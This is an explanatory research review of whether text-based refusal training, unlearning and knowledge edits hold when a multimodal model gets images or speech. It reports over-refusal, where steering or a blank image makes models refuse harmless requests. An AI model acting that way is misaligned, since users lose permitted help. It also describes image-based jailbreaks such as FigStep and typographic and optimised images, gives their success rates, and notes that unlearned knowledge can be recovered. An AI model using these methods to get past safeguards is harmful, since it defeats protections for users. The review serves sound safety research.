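# Whether refusal training, unlearning and knowledge edits made through text hold for image and audio inputs

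## How images and speech reach a language model, and what a safety edit changes

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Developers do much of their safety work on these models after the main training, mostly with written examples. They train the model to decline harmful requests, adjust it to behave as if it had never read certain material, or change particular facts that it states. Many models now also accept images or audio. A vision-language model takes images along with text and answers in text, and an audio-language model does the same with speech or other sound. If one of these models refuses a typed question, the user can photograph the question or speak it aloud instead. Whether the model still refuses depends on how it processes those inputs and on which parts of it the safety work changed.

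### One question in three forms

*Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses Taylor Swift's birthplace, West Reading, Pennsylvania, as its worked example. A user can ask a vision-language model for this fact in at least three ways. The user can type a question that names Swift, upload an image of the same typed question, or upload a photograph of her and ask in text where the person in it was born.

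Typed text reaches the model most directly. A tokeniser splits the text into tokens, and the model looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step lets every position draw on the positions before it, and a small feed-forward network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) then transforms each position separately. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

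A vision encoder, rather than the tokeniser, processes an image of the same sentence. It cuts the image into small square patches and computes a vector for each, and a connector converts those vectors into the format that the language model works with. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the converted vectors enter the language model's context like the embeddings of any other tokens. No separate program transcribes the words first, so the language model has to read the question from the vectors, and the token for "Taylor" appears only if the model writes it.

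With the photograph, the words about a birthplace still arrive as ordinary tokens, but only the patch vectors identify the person, so the model has to connect the face to a person before recalling a fact about them. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark, UNLINK-VL, from pairs of typed and photograph questions that share the same relation and answer and differ only in how they identify the subject. They kept only the people, landmarks and other entities that the models could recognise both by name and by picture. Before any unlearning, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 85.1% of the typed questions and 82.6% of the photograph questions, a small difference of the kind researchers call a modality gap.

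Developers deliberately train models in these skills, including reading text in images, using large amounts of data. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a first stage that trains only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images, visual knowledge and pictures of text. Later stages train the encoder, connector and language model together on roughly two trillion more tokens. The training data included 30 million real-world images of text, about 30 million synthetic ones in further languages, and a large collection of captioned pictures of named things, from landmarks to food.

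### Connectors

The simplest connector is a projection layer, which converts each patch vector separately. LLaVA, an early open vision-language model, used a single linear layer, and its successor, LLaVA-1.5, used a two-layer MLP. A projection layer can keep every patch, so a 336-by-336-pixel image cut into 14-by-14-pixel patches reaches the language model as 576 vectors. Qwen3-VL reduces the number of vectors by merging each two-by-two block of features into one. According to *Towards LLM-Centric Multimodal Fusion* (2025), projection reduces the need to retrain the language model, which preserves what it learned from text.

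A query bottleneck compresses the image instead. It has a fixed number of learned vectors, called queries, each of which uses attention to gather information from all the patches. The Q-Former in BLIP-2 has 32 queries and the resampler in DeepMind's Flamingo has 64. The language model receives one vector per query, regardless of the image's size. *LLaVA-UHD v4* (2026) reports that projection has since spread widely, and describes conflicting evidence on how much the choice affects ordinary accuracy. One earlier study credited large gains to a connector that keeps neighbouring patches together, while another found that the design hardly mattered compared with image resolution and the number of image tokens.

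With cross-attention, the developer adds extra attention layers to the language model, which let text positions attend to the encoder's features as the model generates text. The image vectors stay outside the token sequence. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) traces this design to Flamingo. Flamingo first compresses the image with its resampler, so one model can combine two of these mechanisms. IDEFICS, an open model with the same design, has such layers throughout a language model of nine billion parameters. Each layer has a learned gate that controls how much of the image signal gets in.

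In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) picked LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP (which has a 32-query Q-Former) and IDEFICS to test whether these differences affect safety. All three have language models from the LLaMA family, so the main difference is the connector, although their image encoders also vary.

Some recent models add image information at several layers of the language model, not only at the input. Qwen3-VL takes features from three depths of its vision encoder and adds them to the internal activations of the language model's first three layers, a technique called DeepStack. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares this with the original DeepStack, which adds features from higher-resolution crops of the image, and with the Granite models, which also add visual features at several layers. In all of these models, some image information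 skips the language model's earliest layers, which text cannot do.

### Speech

Audio-language models take in sound in two main ways. In the continuous design, a speech encoder turns the recording into a sequence of vectors, and an adapter projects them into the language model's input space, much as a projection layer does with an image. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) places Qwen2-Audio and Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal in this group. In the discrete design, a neural tokeniser replaces each short stretch of sound with a code from a fixed list. The developer commonly adds these codes to the language model's vocabulary, which *The WER Trap* (2026) compares to treating audio as a foreign language. SpeechGPT and AudioPaLM use the discrete design.

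Rounding sound to the nearest code loses some fine acoustic and timing detail that continuous vectors keep (*Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features?*, 2025). For a safety edit, it matters more that both designs represent the spoken word "birthplace" with different embeddings from the typed word, so the model has to learn any link between the two.

Many voice assistants avoid the problem with a cascade, in which a separate speech recogniser transcribes the recording and a text-only model answers the transcript. A change made through text then applies directly, apart from transcription errors, because the language model receives ordinary tokens. However, the transcript loses tone, accent and emotion. Aloufi and colleagues criticise evaluations for often grouping cascades with models that process sound directly. A refusal rate for "audio" means little without knowing which kind of system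 produced it.

### What a safety edit changes

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers usually fine-tune the model on written requests paired with good responses, then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model, trained on people's preferences, scores the responses. This procedure changes how the model responds to harmful requests, but it is not meant to delete what the model learned about subjects such as explosives or malware.

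Unlearning goes further, changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it lacked chosen knowledge or behaviour. The standard of comparison is a model trained from scratch without the unwanted material. *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the goal as producing nearly the same distribution of outputs and weights as that retraining would. Since retraining a large model for every deletion costs too much, practitioners fine-tune the existing one with a forget set, whose content it should lose, and a retain set, on which it should perform as before.

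A knowledge edit is narrower still. It changes the model's answer to a factual question, such as where a singer was born, often by finding the few feed-forward layers on which recall of that fact depends and rewriting their weights. Both editing and unlearning have to deal with related facts. As *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) explains, an editor changes a premise and checks that its consequences change with it, whereas someone who wants a fact thoroughly removed has to find the other facts from which the model could infer it.

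If the training examples contain only text, all three methods change only the language model. The encoder and the connector are not used to answer typed questions, so fine-tuning on those questions gives them no training signal. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, updated only the language model even when they trained with images.

Within the language model, a developer can update every weight (full fine-tuning) or use LoRA, which takes less compute because it freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices beside them. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, full fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the forget set by 3.8 to 13.2 percentage points more than LoRA did, but it also lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts that the model was supposed to keep by 5.3 to 9.1 points more.

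Training with images or audio lets developers intervene in other parts of the model. Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, sort existing methods by what they modify. Some change the weights of the whole model, the vision encoder alone, or selected layers. Others change no weights and instead mask or steer the model's activations while it answers. For speech, Liu (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models*, trained the audio adapter together with LoRA matrices in the language model's attention layers, a total of 12.3 million parameters, or about 0.14% of the model.

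### The main unlearning methods

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards. Training normally raises the probability that the model gives to the correct continuation; gradient ascent lowers it on the forget set, by minimising

$$L_{GA}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where θ stands for the model's weights, D_f for the forget set, x for a question and y for the answer that the model should lose. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the procedure keeps pushing after the answer has become vanishingly unlikely. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that a model trained this way soon loses its general usefulness and produces gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. In practice, developers add further terms to the loss, typically one that rewards a refusal and one that holds the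 model close to its old behaviour on harmless inputs.

Preference-based unlearning adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for fitting models to human judgements. DPO trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the original model. For unlearning, the true answer becomes the rejected one, and a false answer or a refusal becomes the preferred one. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, drops the preferred answer and only penalises the true one. Its updates shrink once the true answer has become improbable, and in their analysis the model moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than under gradient ascent.

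Refusal tuning is simpler. The developer pairs questions from the forget set with a reply such as "I don't know" and fine-tunes the model on the pairs. This makes unlearning almost indistinguishable from refusal training. Liu's paper on speech classes gradient ascent as an attempt to remove information from the weights, and refusal tuning and DPO with refusals as changes in behaviour. It still counts all of them as unlearning because the practical aim is to stop leaks when people use the model.

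Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, trains the model's internal activations rather than its choice of answer. *The WMDP Benchmark* introduced it alongside 3,668 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. RMU picks one random direction before training, then trains the model to produce activations close to a scaled copy of that direction when it reads text on the forbidden subject, while keeping activations for other text where they were. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) gives the formula for this target. The changes fall within a small window of MLP layers, according to *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025). On forbidden text, the layers above that window receive something close to noise. When the forget set is text, RMU learns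 to redirect the activations that text produces. A photograph of the same subject may or may not produce activations similar enough to trigger the redirection.

### Suppression and removal

When a model stops giving an answer, the knowledge behind it may have been removed or only suppressed. Suppression keeps knowledge from appearing under some queries, while removal leaves nothing that other queries or a little retraining could recover. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds an intermediate level, where the knowledge is weakened but still present, and classifies most gradient-based methods as suppression.

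Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, count information as removed only if the weights after unlearning share zero mutual information with it. For example, if a model has unlearned whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, its weights should be the same whichever year is correct, apart from the randomness of training. Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and then tested them on others that couldn't be inferred from the first set. For knowledge from the original training, this recovered at least 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. That held for every method they tried, including RMU, as long as unlearning had left the model otherwise useful.

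That result is persuasive because the retraining facts were separate from the test facts. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also reports rapid recovery after gradient ascent, NPO and "I don't know" tuning, but the researchers retrained on the forget set itself, which could have taught the model the material again.

Refusals can hide knowledge that remains in a model. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) tested a method for multimodal models that has one component aimed at knowledge and another aimed at behaviour. With the knowledge component switched off, the model still refused reliably but forgot less, as measured by a forced-choice test in which it must pick one of the given answers. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for such results: the stage that turns internal activations into words can become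 insensitive to information that the activations still carry.

For harmful requests, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of requests that a chosen judge counts as answered. This rate depends heavily on the judge. Balaji and colleagues use two. One searches for any of 28 refusal phrases and counts every response without one as a successful attack, even if it is incoherent. The other, Llama Guard 4, is a classifier that labels responses safe or unsafe. Chakraborty and colleagues used the same two kinds of judge on LLaVA-1.5 before any unlearning. On one set of typed harmful requests, the phrase search gave an attack success rate of 48.4% and the classifier gave 16.2%. Both rates describe behaviour only on the requests that the testers sent, so a fall in either could reflect either suppression or removal.

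### Two expectations about other input forms

The architecture suggests that a change made through text should hold for every kind of input, because the language model processes whatever the user sends and writes the reply. Chakraborty and colleagues call the language modality an information bottleneck and reason that a language model trained on text to avoid harmful output should avoid it whatever the input. If they are right, developers don't need to collect harmful images, recordings and combinations of the two for each new kind of input. In their experiments, unlearning with images and text took up to six times the computation of unlearning with text alone.

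In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) give reason to expect the opposite. They observe that a model's capabilities come from far more, and more varied, data than its safety training covers, so the model can understand some inputs that it has never learned to refuse. They call this mismatched generalization. Their clearest example is Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters, digits and a few symbols. Claude v1.3 refused a request in plain English but complied when the same request came in Base64. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies the same explanation to more recent training methods, and Balaji and colleagues extend it to images. The explanation closely fits a model that has trained on trillions of tokens of mixed text and pictures but has learned to refuse mainly from typed examples.

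The Base64 result is also evidence against the simple form of the architectural argument. The encoded requests were text and passed through every layer of the same language model, yet the refusal failed. So a shared path is not enough, and the input also has to produce the internal activations to which the safety training attached the refusal. But mismatched generalization does not imply that a text edit must fail on every unfamiliar input. Wei and colleagues mention claims that safety training carries over between languages, and urge caution only about how far it does. The disagreement is therefore about whether a pictured sentence, a photograph or a recording produces activations close enough to those of typed text in the layers that the edit changed, which can be measured. The answer may well differ between a refusal and a fact, or between one connector and another.

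Liu and colleagues use a notation for experiments that can show whether unlearning done through text holds for image inputs. T stands for text alone, M stands for an image with a question, and an arrow points from the form used in unlearning to the form used in the test.

| Setting | The model unlearns from | The test question |
|---|---|---|
| T→T | a passage that names the singer | names the singer |
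| T→M | a passage that names the singer | shows a photograph |
| M→T | a photograph with a passage about "the person in the picture" | names the singer |
| M→M | a photograph with a passage about "the person in the picture" | shows a different photograph |

T→M should show about as much forgetting as T→T if the language model is a true bottleneck, and less if mismatched generalization is the better guide. Models often start from different scores in the two forms, so Liu and colleagues compare each drop as a share of the score before unlearning.

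In UNLINK-VL, M means a photograph of the subject, which the model must recognise, whereas Balaji and colleagues test text unlearning with pictures of written requests, which the model only has to read. The M→T setting also matters in practice, because a person may request deletion by supplying a photograph, and later users may ask about that person by name.

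## Why refusal learned from text can weaken when an image is present

Researchers can test whether images trigger a refusal learned from text by computing a refusal direction, which is a vector, from text prompts and comparing it with the activations that images produce. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) did this with five recent vision-language models in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*. Shifting a model's activations along the text direction made it refuse more unsafe images, so part of what the model learned from text does apply to images. But the activations for harmless images also lay towards the refusing side, and a simple shift made some models refuse nearly everything.

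### Computing a refusal direction

The activation that matters most here is the one at the last position of the input, a vector of several thousand numbers, because the model begins its reply from it. D'Incà and colleagues gave each model 100 harmful written instructions and 100 harmless ones. They kept the harmful instructions that the model refused and the harmless ones that it answered, and recorded this vector for each one at every layer. The refusal direction at layer ℓ is the difference between the two averages:

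$$d^{\ell} = \mu^{\ell}_{ref} - \mu^{\ell}_{acc}$$

Dividing this vector by its length gives a direction of length one, written d̂. The projection of a new input is the dot product of its activation h with d̂. A larger projection means that the input looks more like the refused prompts. Because the refused prompts were all harmful and the accepted ones all harmless, the direction mixes detecting harm with refusing, which may be separate processes inside the model.

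As an example with invented numbers, suppose activations have two coordinates. Two refused prompts produce (1, 2) and (3, 2), which average (2, 2), and two accepted prompts produce (−2, −2) and (0, −2), which average (−1, −2). Subtracting the accepted average from the refused average gives (3, 4), and dividing by its length, 5, gives d̂ = (0.6, 0.8). A new typed request with activation (2, 1) then has a projection of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0, which is on the refusing side. Another with activation (−1, −1) has a projection of −1.4, on the accepting side.

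Researchers can also change an activation while the model runs, which they call steering. D'Incà and colleagues started with a rule that exaggerates whichever way an input already leans:

$$\bar{h} = h + \alpha\,(h\cdot\hat{d})\,\hat{d}$$

where α sets the strength. With α = 1, the request at (2, 1) moves to (3.2, 2.6), deeper into the refusing side, while the one at (−1, −1) moves to (−1.84, −2.12), further from it. Earlier work on text-only models used the same direction the other way, suppressing it to stop a model refusing.

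### Safe images also fall on the refusing side

In the first test on images, a captioning task, D'Incà and colleagues showed safe and unsafe images to Qwen3-VL, Google's Gemma 3 and InternVL 3.5, and steered each model one layer at a time. They counted a reply as a refusal if it matched a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". At most layers the models refused unsafe images more often than safe ones, although the steering directions came entirely from text. Steering worked badly at some layers, such as layer 10 of Gemma 3, where it made the model reject 96.4% of safe queries.

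Increasing α, the strength of the push, didn't solve this. As α rose, Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5 refused more unsafe images but also more safe ones, and their accuracy fell on MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning about images across many subjects. Gemma 3 refused fewer safe images at its best layer, but its safety had already worsened by α = 2.

Over-refusal of this kind also happens without images. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering text models towards refusal made refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rise together. It compares 11 sets of refusals and finds that their directions differ but share a large common component.

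When D'Incà and colleagues plotted Gemma 3's activations, safe and unsafe images both projected strongly onto the refusal direction. In the two-dimensional example, suppose a harmless photograph produces (4, 4) and a dangerous one (7, 6). Their projections are 5.6 and 9.0, both positive, so the steering rule pushes both towards refusal. It pushes the harmless photograph harder than it pushed the dangerous typed request.

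To measure how well the direction tells the two kinds of image apart, the researchers defined a separation score:

$$\mathrm{Sep}^{\ell} = \operatorname*{mean}_{unsafe}\,\cos(h^{\ell},\hat{d}^{\ell}) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{safe}\,\cos(h^{\ell},\hat{d}^{\ell})$$

The cosine is the projection divided by the length of the activation, so it always lies between −1 and 1. A high score means the activations for unsafe images point along the refusal direction and those for safe images don't. In the example, the cosines are about 0.98 for the dangerous photograph and 0.99 for the harmless one, so the score is about −0.01. The real scores were low in all three models, and close to zero in Gemma 3.

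D'Incà and colleagues correct for this by subtracting what all images have in common. They fed each model 128 randomly coloured images, averaged the resulting activations, and subtracted that average from the activation of every real image. Random colours have no subject matter, so the average should reflect the presence of an image rather than its content. The method also doesn't require collecting unsafe images.

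If the coloured images in the example average (5, 5), the harmless photograph moves to (−1, −1) and the dangerous one to (2, 1). These are the positions of the two typed requests, and the separation score rises to 1.88. Real activations don't match this closely, but the score rose across layers in all three models. Eight coloured images worked nearly as well as 128, which suggests that the component common to all images is large and consistent.

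### Steering after the correction

The researchers built this correction into a method called MARS, for Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering, which requires no training. MARS computes the centred activation, h_c, and steers only if its projection onto the refusal direction is positive. An image that now falls on the accepting side passes through unchanged. For the others, MARS works out the strength from the position of the input:

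$$s = \max(0,\; h_c\cdot\hat{d})\,\hat{d}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{r}{\lVert s\rVert}, \qquad \bar{h} = h + \alpha s$$

r is the distance from h_c to the nearer of the two text averages, refused or accepted. The method limits the step to this length because a longer one might move the activation into a region unlike anything in the model's training. For the dangerous photograph, s is (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2. The nearer text average is the refused one at (2, 2), at a distance of 1 from h_c, so α is 0.5 and the activation moves from (7, 6) to (7.6, 6.8).

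Under these formulas, the push always has length r, and the projection determines only whether MARS steers. An image barely on the refusing side can therefore get as long a push as one well inside it, so MARS depends a good deal on accurate centring.

MARS steers a single layer, and only for the first token of the reply, which largely determines the rest. It chooses the layer by testing how well the text direction works on new prompts, how accurately the layer separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and how clearly harmless prompts fall on the accepting side. The chosen layers ranged from 22 to 26.

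D'Incà and colleagues tested MARS on five models. The table gives percentages without and with MARS. The videos are unsafe clips paired with harmless-sounding prompts. MMMU is the predecessor of MMMU-Pro.

| Model | Safe images refused | Unsafe images refused | Unsafe videos refused | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1 → 1.3 | 18.2 → 43.3 | not tested | 39.8 → 39.8 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1 → 7.3 | 0.2 → 68.1 | 28.8 → 69.2 | 50.1 → 50.1 |
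| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.5 → 10.3 | 11.2 → 70.4 | 4.7 → 11.9 | 51.3 → 51.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1 → 2.2 | 14.2 → 78.5 | 28.8 → 88.2 | 50.8 → 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1 → 0.6 | 22.9 → 51.1 | 26.2 → 78.2 | 50.8 → 38.2 |

Refusals of unsafe images rose on every model. MARS raised them by 28.1 percentage points on LLaVA-1.5, even though that model refuses so few typed requests that the researchers had only 33 refusals from which to compute the direction.

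The loss of usefulness from steering varied a good deal. InternVL 3.5 refused one safe image in ten. Qwen3.5 lost about a quarter of its MMMU score, and its MMMU-Pro score fell from 35.6% to 24.5%. D'Incà and colleagues attribute this to modest over-refusal, but "modest" understates a loss of that size. The problem barely showed up in the captioning test, where Qwen3.5 refused only 0.6% of the safe images. A low refusal rate on easy, harmless requests is therefore weak evidence that a steered model is still useful.

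Without the centring step, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images and 97.1% of unsafe ones, so it did not distinguish between them. InternVL 3.5 refused 63.9% of safe images without centring. The benefit was less clear on Qwen3-VL, where centring cut refusals of safe images from 14.8% to 2.2% but also cut refusals of unsafe ones from 97.9% to 78.5%.

Training on images can work better or worse than MARS, depending on the model. SASA, a rival method that uses a classifier trained on multimodal safety data, made InternVL 3.5 refuse 76.9% of the unsafe videos, compared with 11.9% for MARS. But SASA also made Gemma 3 refuse 71.1% of safe images.

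### Whether the shift causes the failure

MARS shows that pushing activations along the text direction can produce refusals, but it doesn't explain why the unmodified models refused so rarely. If anything, their low refusal rate is harder to explain because their image activations already lay towards the refusing side. Several other groups have studied the same problem by comparing a request with an image to the same request without one.

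In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with two older models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. They made a text version of each request by replacing its image with a caption. A simple classifier trained on the models' activations for the text versions could tell safe requests from unsafe ones about 90% of the time in the middle layers. On the versions with images, it labelled about 70% of the unsafe requests as safe.

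They then compared the shift in activations from text to image with the direction from the average unsafe text request to the average safe one. The cosine similarity was above 0.7 for requests that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. Even blank images moved activations towards the safe side. These results are correlations, in samples that the researchers had sorted by outcome. But when they removed the safety-related part of the shift while the model ran, LLaVA-1.5's attack success rate on pictures of written harmful requests fell from 62.4% to 8.5%. This is evidence that the shift causes refusal to weaken, unless any change of similar size would have disrupted the answers just as much.

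Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, tested that possibility. They measured the average shift that harmless images cause in the activations for a request. They then subtracted this shift while the model processed attack images paired with harmful requests that it refused as text. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 refused 15.9% of these requests when the images were present. Subtracting the shift at layer 16 raised the refusal rate to 61.9%, while subtracting a random vector of the same length, as a control, left it at 15.9%.

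The same pattern held in 13 of 15 combinations of model and layer, across five models. Harmless and attack images shifted activations in nearly the same direction, and on LLaVA-1.5 the attack images shifted them further. Much of the effect seems to come from the presence of an image, and some from its content. But the direction is specific to each model. The vectors for two models with activations of the same size were almost at right angles, and neither vector restored refusals in the other model.

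These are the best-controlled results of the group, and the direction of the effect looks solid, but its size is much less certain because it depends on how refusals are counted. Yin and colleagues counted refusals by searching for set phrases at the first step of the reply. When they rescored the replies with a language model as judge, 81% to 95% counted as refusals before any intervention, because the judge also accepted soft refusals and deflections. Under this scoring, the image shift still had a larger effect than the random vector in 13 of 15 cases, but the average gain fell from 41 percentage points to 8.

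### Failing to see harm, or failing to refuse

Zou and colleagues take the shift to mean that the model misjudges a harmful request as safe. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*. They object that in many of the test requests, the harmful part was moved from the words into the picture. For example, "Demonstrate how to hack into personal devices" becomes "Demonstrate how to perform this activity", with an image of hacking. If the model answers, the new wording may be as responsible as the image, and some harms, such as fraud, are hard to recognise from a picture.

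Wei and colleagues kept the harmful request in text and added an image. On LLaVA-1.5, even a blank image raised the attack success rate by 28 percentage points. In the model's middle and later layers, a simple classifier could separate three groups of requests almost perfectly: harmless ones, harmful ones that the model refused, and harmful ones that it answered. Many of the harmful answers also included safety warnings. The researchers conclude that the model detects the harm but fails to refuse.

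The warnings are persuasive evidence, because a model that had classified a request as harmless would probably not add one. The classifier is weaker evidence, because the model may not use the information that the classifier finds in its activations, and the classifier may also be picking up other differences between the sets of requests. One account may be right when only the picture conveys the harm, and the other when the text states it.

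To test causation, Wei and colleagues used harmful requests with images to compute a vector from the model's average internal representation of refused requests to that of answered ones. Adding this vector turned 67.7% to 80.1% of LLaVA-1.5's refusals into harmful answers. Removing the image's contribution along the vector cut the attack success rate on one test set from 77.3% to 12.2%, with little change on ordinary tasks. In their tests, the correction by Zou and colleagues lowered the same rate only to 67.2%.

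Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, studied a different kind of refusal, where the image doesn't contain enough information to answer the question. They built a direction from questions that the model had answered or refused, and compared it with random and shuffled versions. They concluded that the direction can influence the model's replies, but not that the unmodified model's refusals depend on that direction alone. The same limit applies to steering experiments with harmful requests.

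### Which way images move a model

The studies seem to disagree about the direction of the shift, probably in part because they measure different things. Zou and colleagues subtract the activation of a matching text request, so they measure movement, and they find that images move activations towards the accepting side. D'Incà and colleagues find images on the refusing side, but they measure only position, without a matching text request. If a typed request had a projection of 12 and the same request with an image had 9, the image would have moved the request towards acceptance but left it well on the refusing side.

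Yin and colleagues agree with Zou and colleagues on this point, although their term "refusal direction" is easy to misread. They report that the image shift aligns with this text-derived direction in all 15 cases, with an average cosine of 0.35. They describe the direction as running from refusal to compliance and subtract it to restore refusals, so it appears to point the opposite way from the one in MARS.

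The effect of an image also varies between models. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached the same blank white image to every request and looked only at the replies. Refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects rose from 12% to 63% on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 12% to 46% on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and from 11% to 34% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but didn't change significantly on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The image had almost no effect on replies to plainly neutral instructions in three of the four models. On harmful requests, it cut the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 18% to zero.

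By contrast, the blank image raised the attack success rate on two open models, from 48% to 81% on Pixtral-12B and by 39 percentage points on LLaVA-1.5. Yin and colleagues restored refusals on both models by subtracting the image shift from their activations, which is consistent with this result. Whether an image weakens refusal therefore depends on the particular model, and a developer can't infer it from the architecture.

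Zhang and colleagues also found effects that are hard to justify as caution. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate differed by 22 percentage points between a black image and a white one. If activations depend on colour in the same way, averaging over random colours, as MARS does, would only partly correct for this. On Qwen3-VL, adding a large blank image raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 54% to 86%, while padding the text to the same number of tokens left it at 54%.

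Qwen3-VL seems the most likely model to be pushed towards refusal by images. Without centring, steering made it refuse 14.8% of safe images, and even a blank image makes it more cautious about harmless text. But Zhang and colleagues didn't inspect its activations, and D'Incà and colleagues didn't compare the same requests with and without an image, so the link between the two results is a guess.

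## Harmful requests delivered as pictures

In the experiments with blank images, the whole request was typed. Attackers usually move some or all of the harmful content into the image, away from the typed words that the model learned to refuse. In early tests, this defeated refusal on most open models. Recent results are mixed, and on some models the same prompt now succeeds more often as typed text than as an image.

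### Kinds of image attack

The most direct attack is to write the harmful request inside the picture. The typed text is harmless and only refers to the image. The model has to read the request from the image vectors, as it does when a picture contains a question about a singer's birthplace.

In another kind of attack, the picture supplies the harmful part of an otherwise harmless question, as in the earlier example of a picture of hacking. MM-SafetyBench, a test set from 2024, contains many such pairs of pictures and questions, some with words added to the picture.

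An attacker can also optimise an image by adjusting its pixels until the model tends to give the desired reply. The image doesn't have to contain readable words or relevant objects, but the attacker usually needs the weights of the target model or a similar one. Optimised images can also mislead models about ordinary content. In *MultiTrust*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested 21 models on captioning pictures of simple objects, and optimisation cut most models' accuracy from over 90% to below 20%.

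In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) compared all of these on one model, a version of MiniGPT-4 built on Meta's Llama 2. They chose 150 harmful questions, across three topics, that had not produced harmful answers when typed as text. Their own attack, which writes the request in the picture, succeeded on 69% of the questions on average. Pictures related to the question succeeded on 33%, and two kinds of optimised image on 15% and 27%. The researchers were comparing their own method with rivals, which may have favoured it, but the ranking suggests that legible words were the most serious problem for this model.

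The term "typographic attack" predates this work and originally referred to a misleading label that makes a model misidentify an object, as when the word "dog" on a photograph of a cat leads the model to report a dog. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) found that such labels worked better when the words were more similar to the image, and when the attacker could reuse the same words on several images. These tests contain no harmful requests, so they don't measure refusal. Gong and colleagues describe the words in the older attack as competing with the user's typed instruction, whereas in FigStep the two work together.

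### The first large tests

Gong and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 500 questions on ten topics that OpenAI or Meta prohibited, and checked them by hand. They sent each question to six open vision-language models five times as text and five times as a FigStep image. They counted an attack as successful if any of the five replies was harmful. People graded all 66,000 replies from the paper's experiments. The average attack success rate was 44.8% for typed questions and 82.5% for images.

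The averages combine models that differed widely in how well they refused typed questions. With Llama 2 as its language model, MiniGPT-4's attack success rate rose from 23.8% for typed questions to 82.6% for pictures. With Vicuna-13B, which had less safety training, it rose only from 83.4% to 85.2%, because the model already rarely refused typed questions. CogVLM had the largest rise, from 8.2% to 87.0%, but its low rate for typed questions was mostly due to confusion. It often replied that the image did not contain the information, although there was no image. Without CogVLM, the average gap shrinks from about 38 percentage points to 29.

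FigStep also rewords the request and adds a typed instruction, so its success can't all be due to the image. Gong and colleagues separated these effects using 50 questions and three models. When they typed all of FigStep's words as text, the attack succeeded 60% of the time on LLaVA-1.5, 30% on MiniGPT-4 and 0% on CogVLM. When they split the same words between picture and text, as FigStep does, the rates were 92%, 90% and 82%. This comparison is the fairest evidence that the input form mattered.

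But when the researchers put the original question in a picture and asked the model to answer it, the attack succeeded 0%, 26% and 4% of the time on the three models, compared with 32%, 18% and 10% for the typed question. The picture made the attack less effective on two models and more effective on the other, so even in 2023, turning a harmful question into an image did not consistently make it more dangerous.

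*MultiTrust* extended the tests to 21 models, four of them proprietary. One test used 600 image-text pairs in which screenshots contained a harmful request, a known text jailbreak (wording designed to get past refusal), or both. Another test used 468 samples: 200 from FigStep, 168 from MM-SafetyBench and 100 simple pictures of short harmful requests. A trained classifier labelled each attack as successful or unsuccessful, and a keyword search identified refusals.

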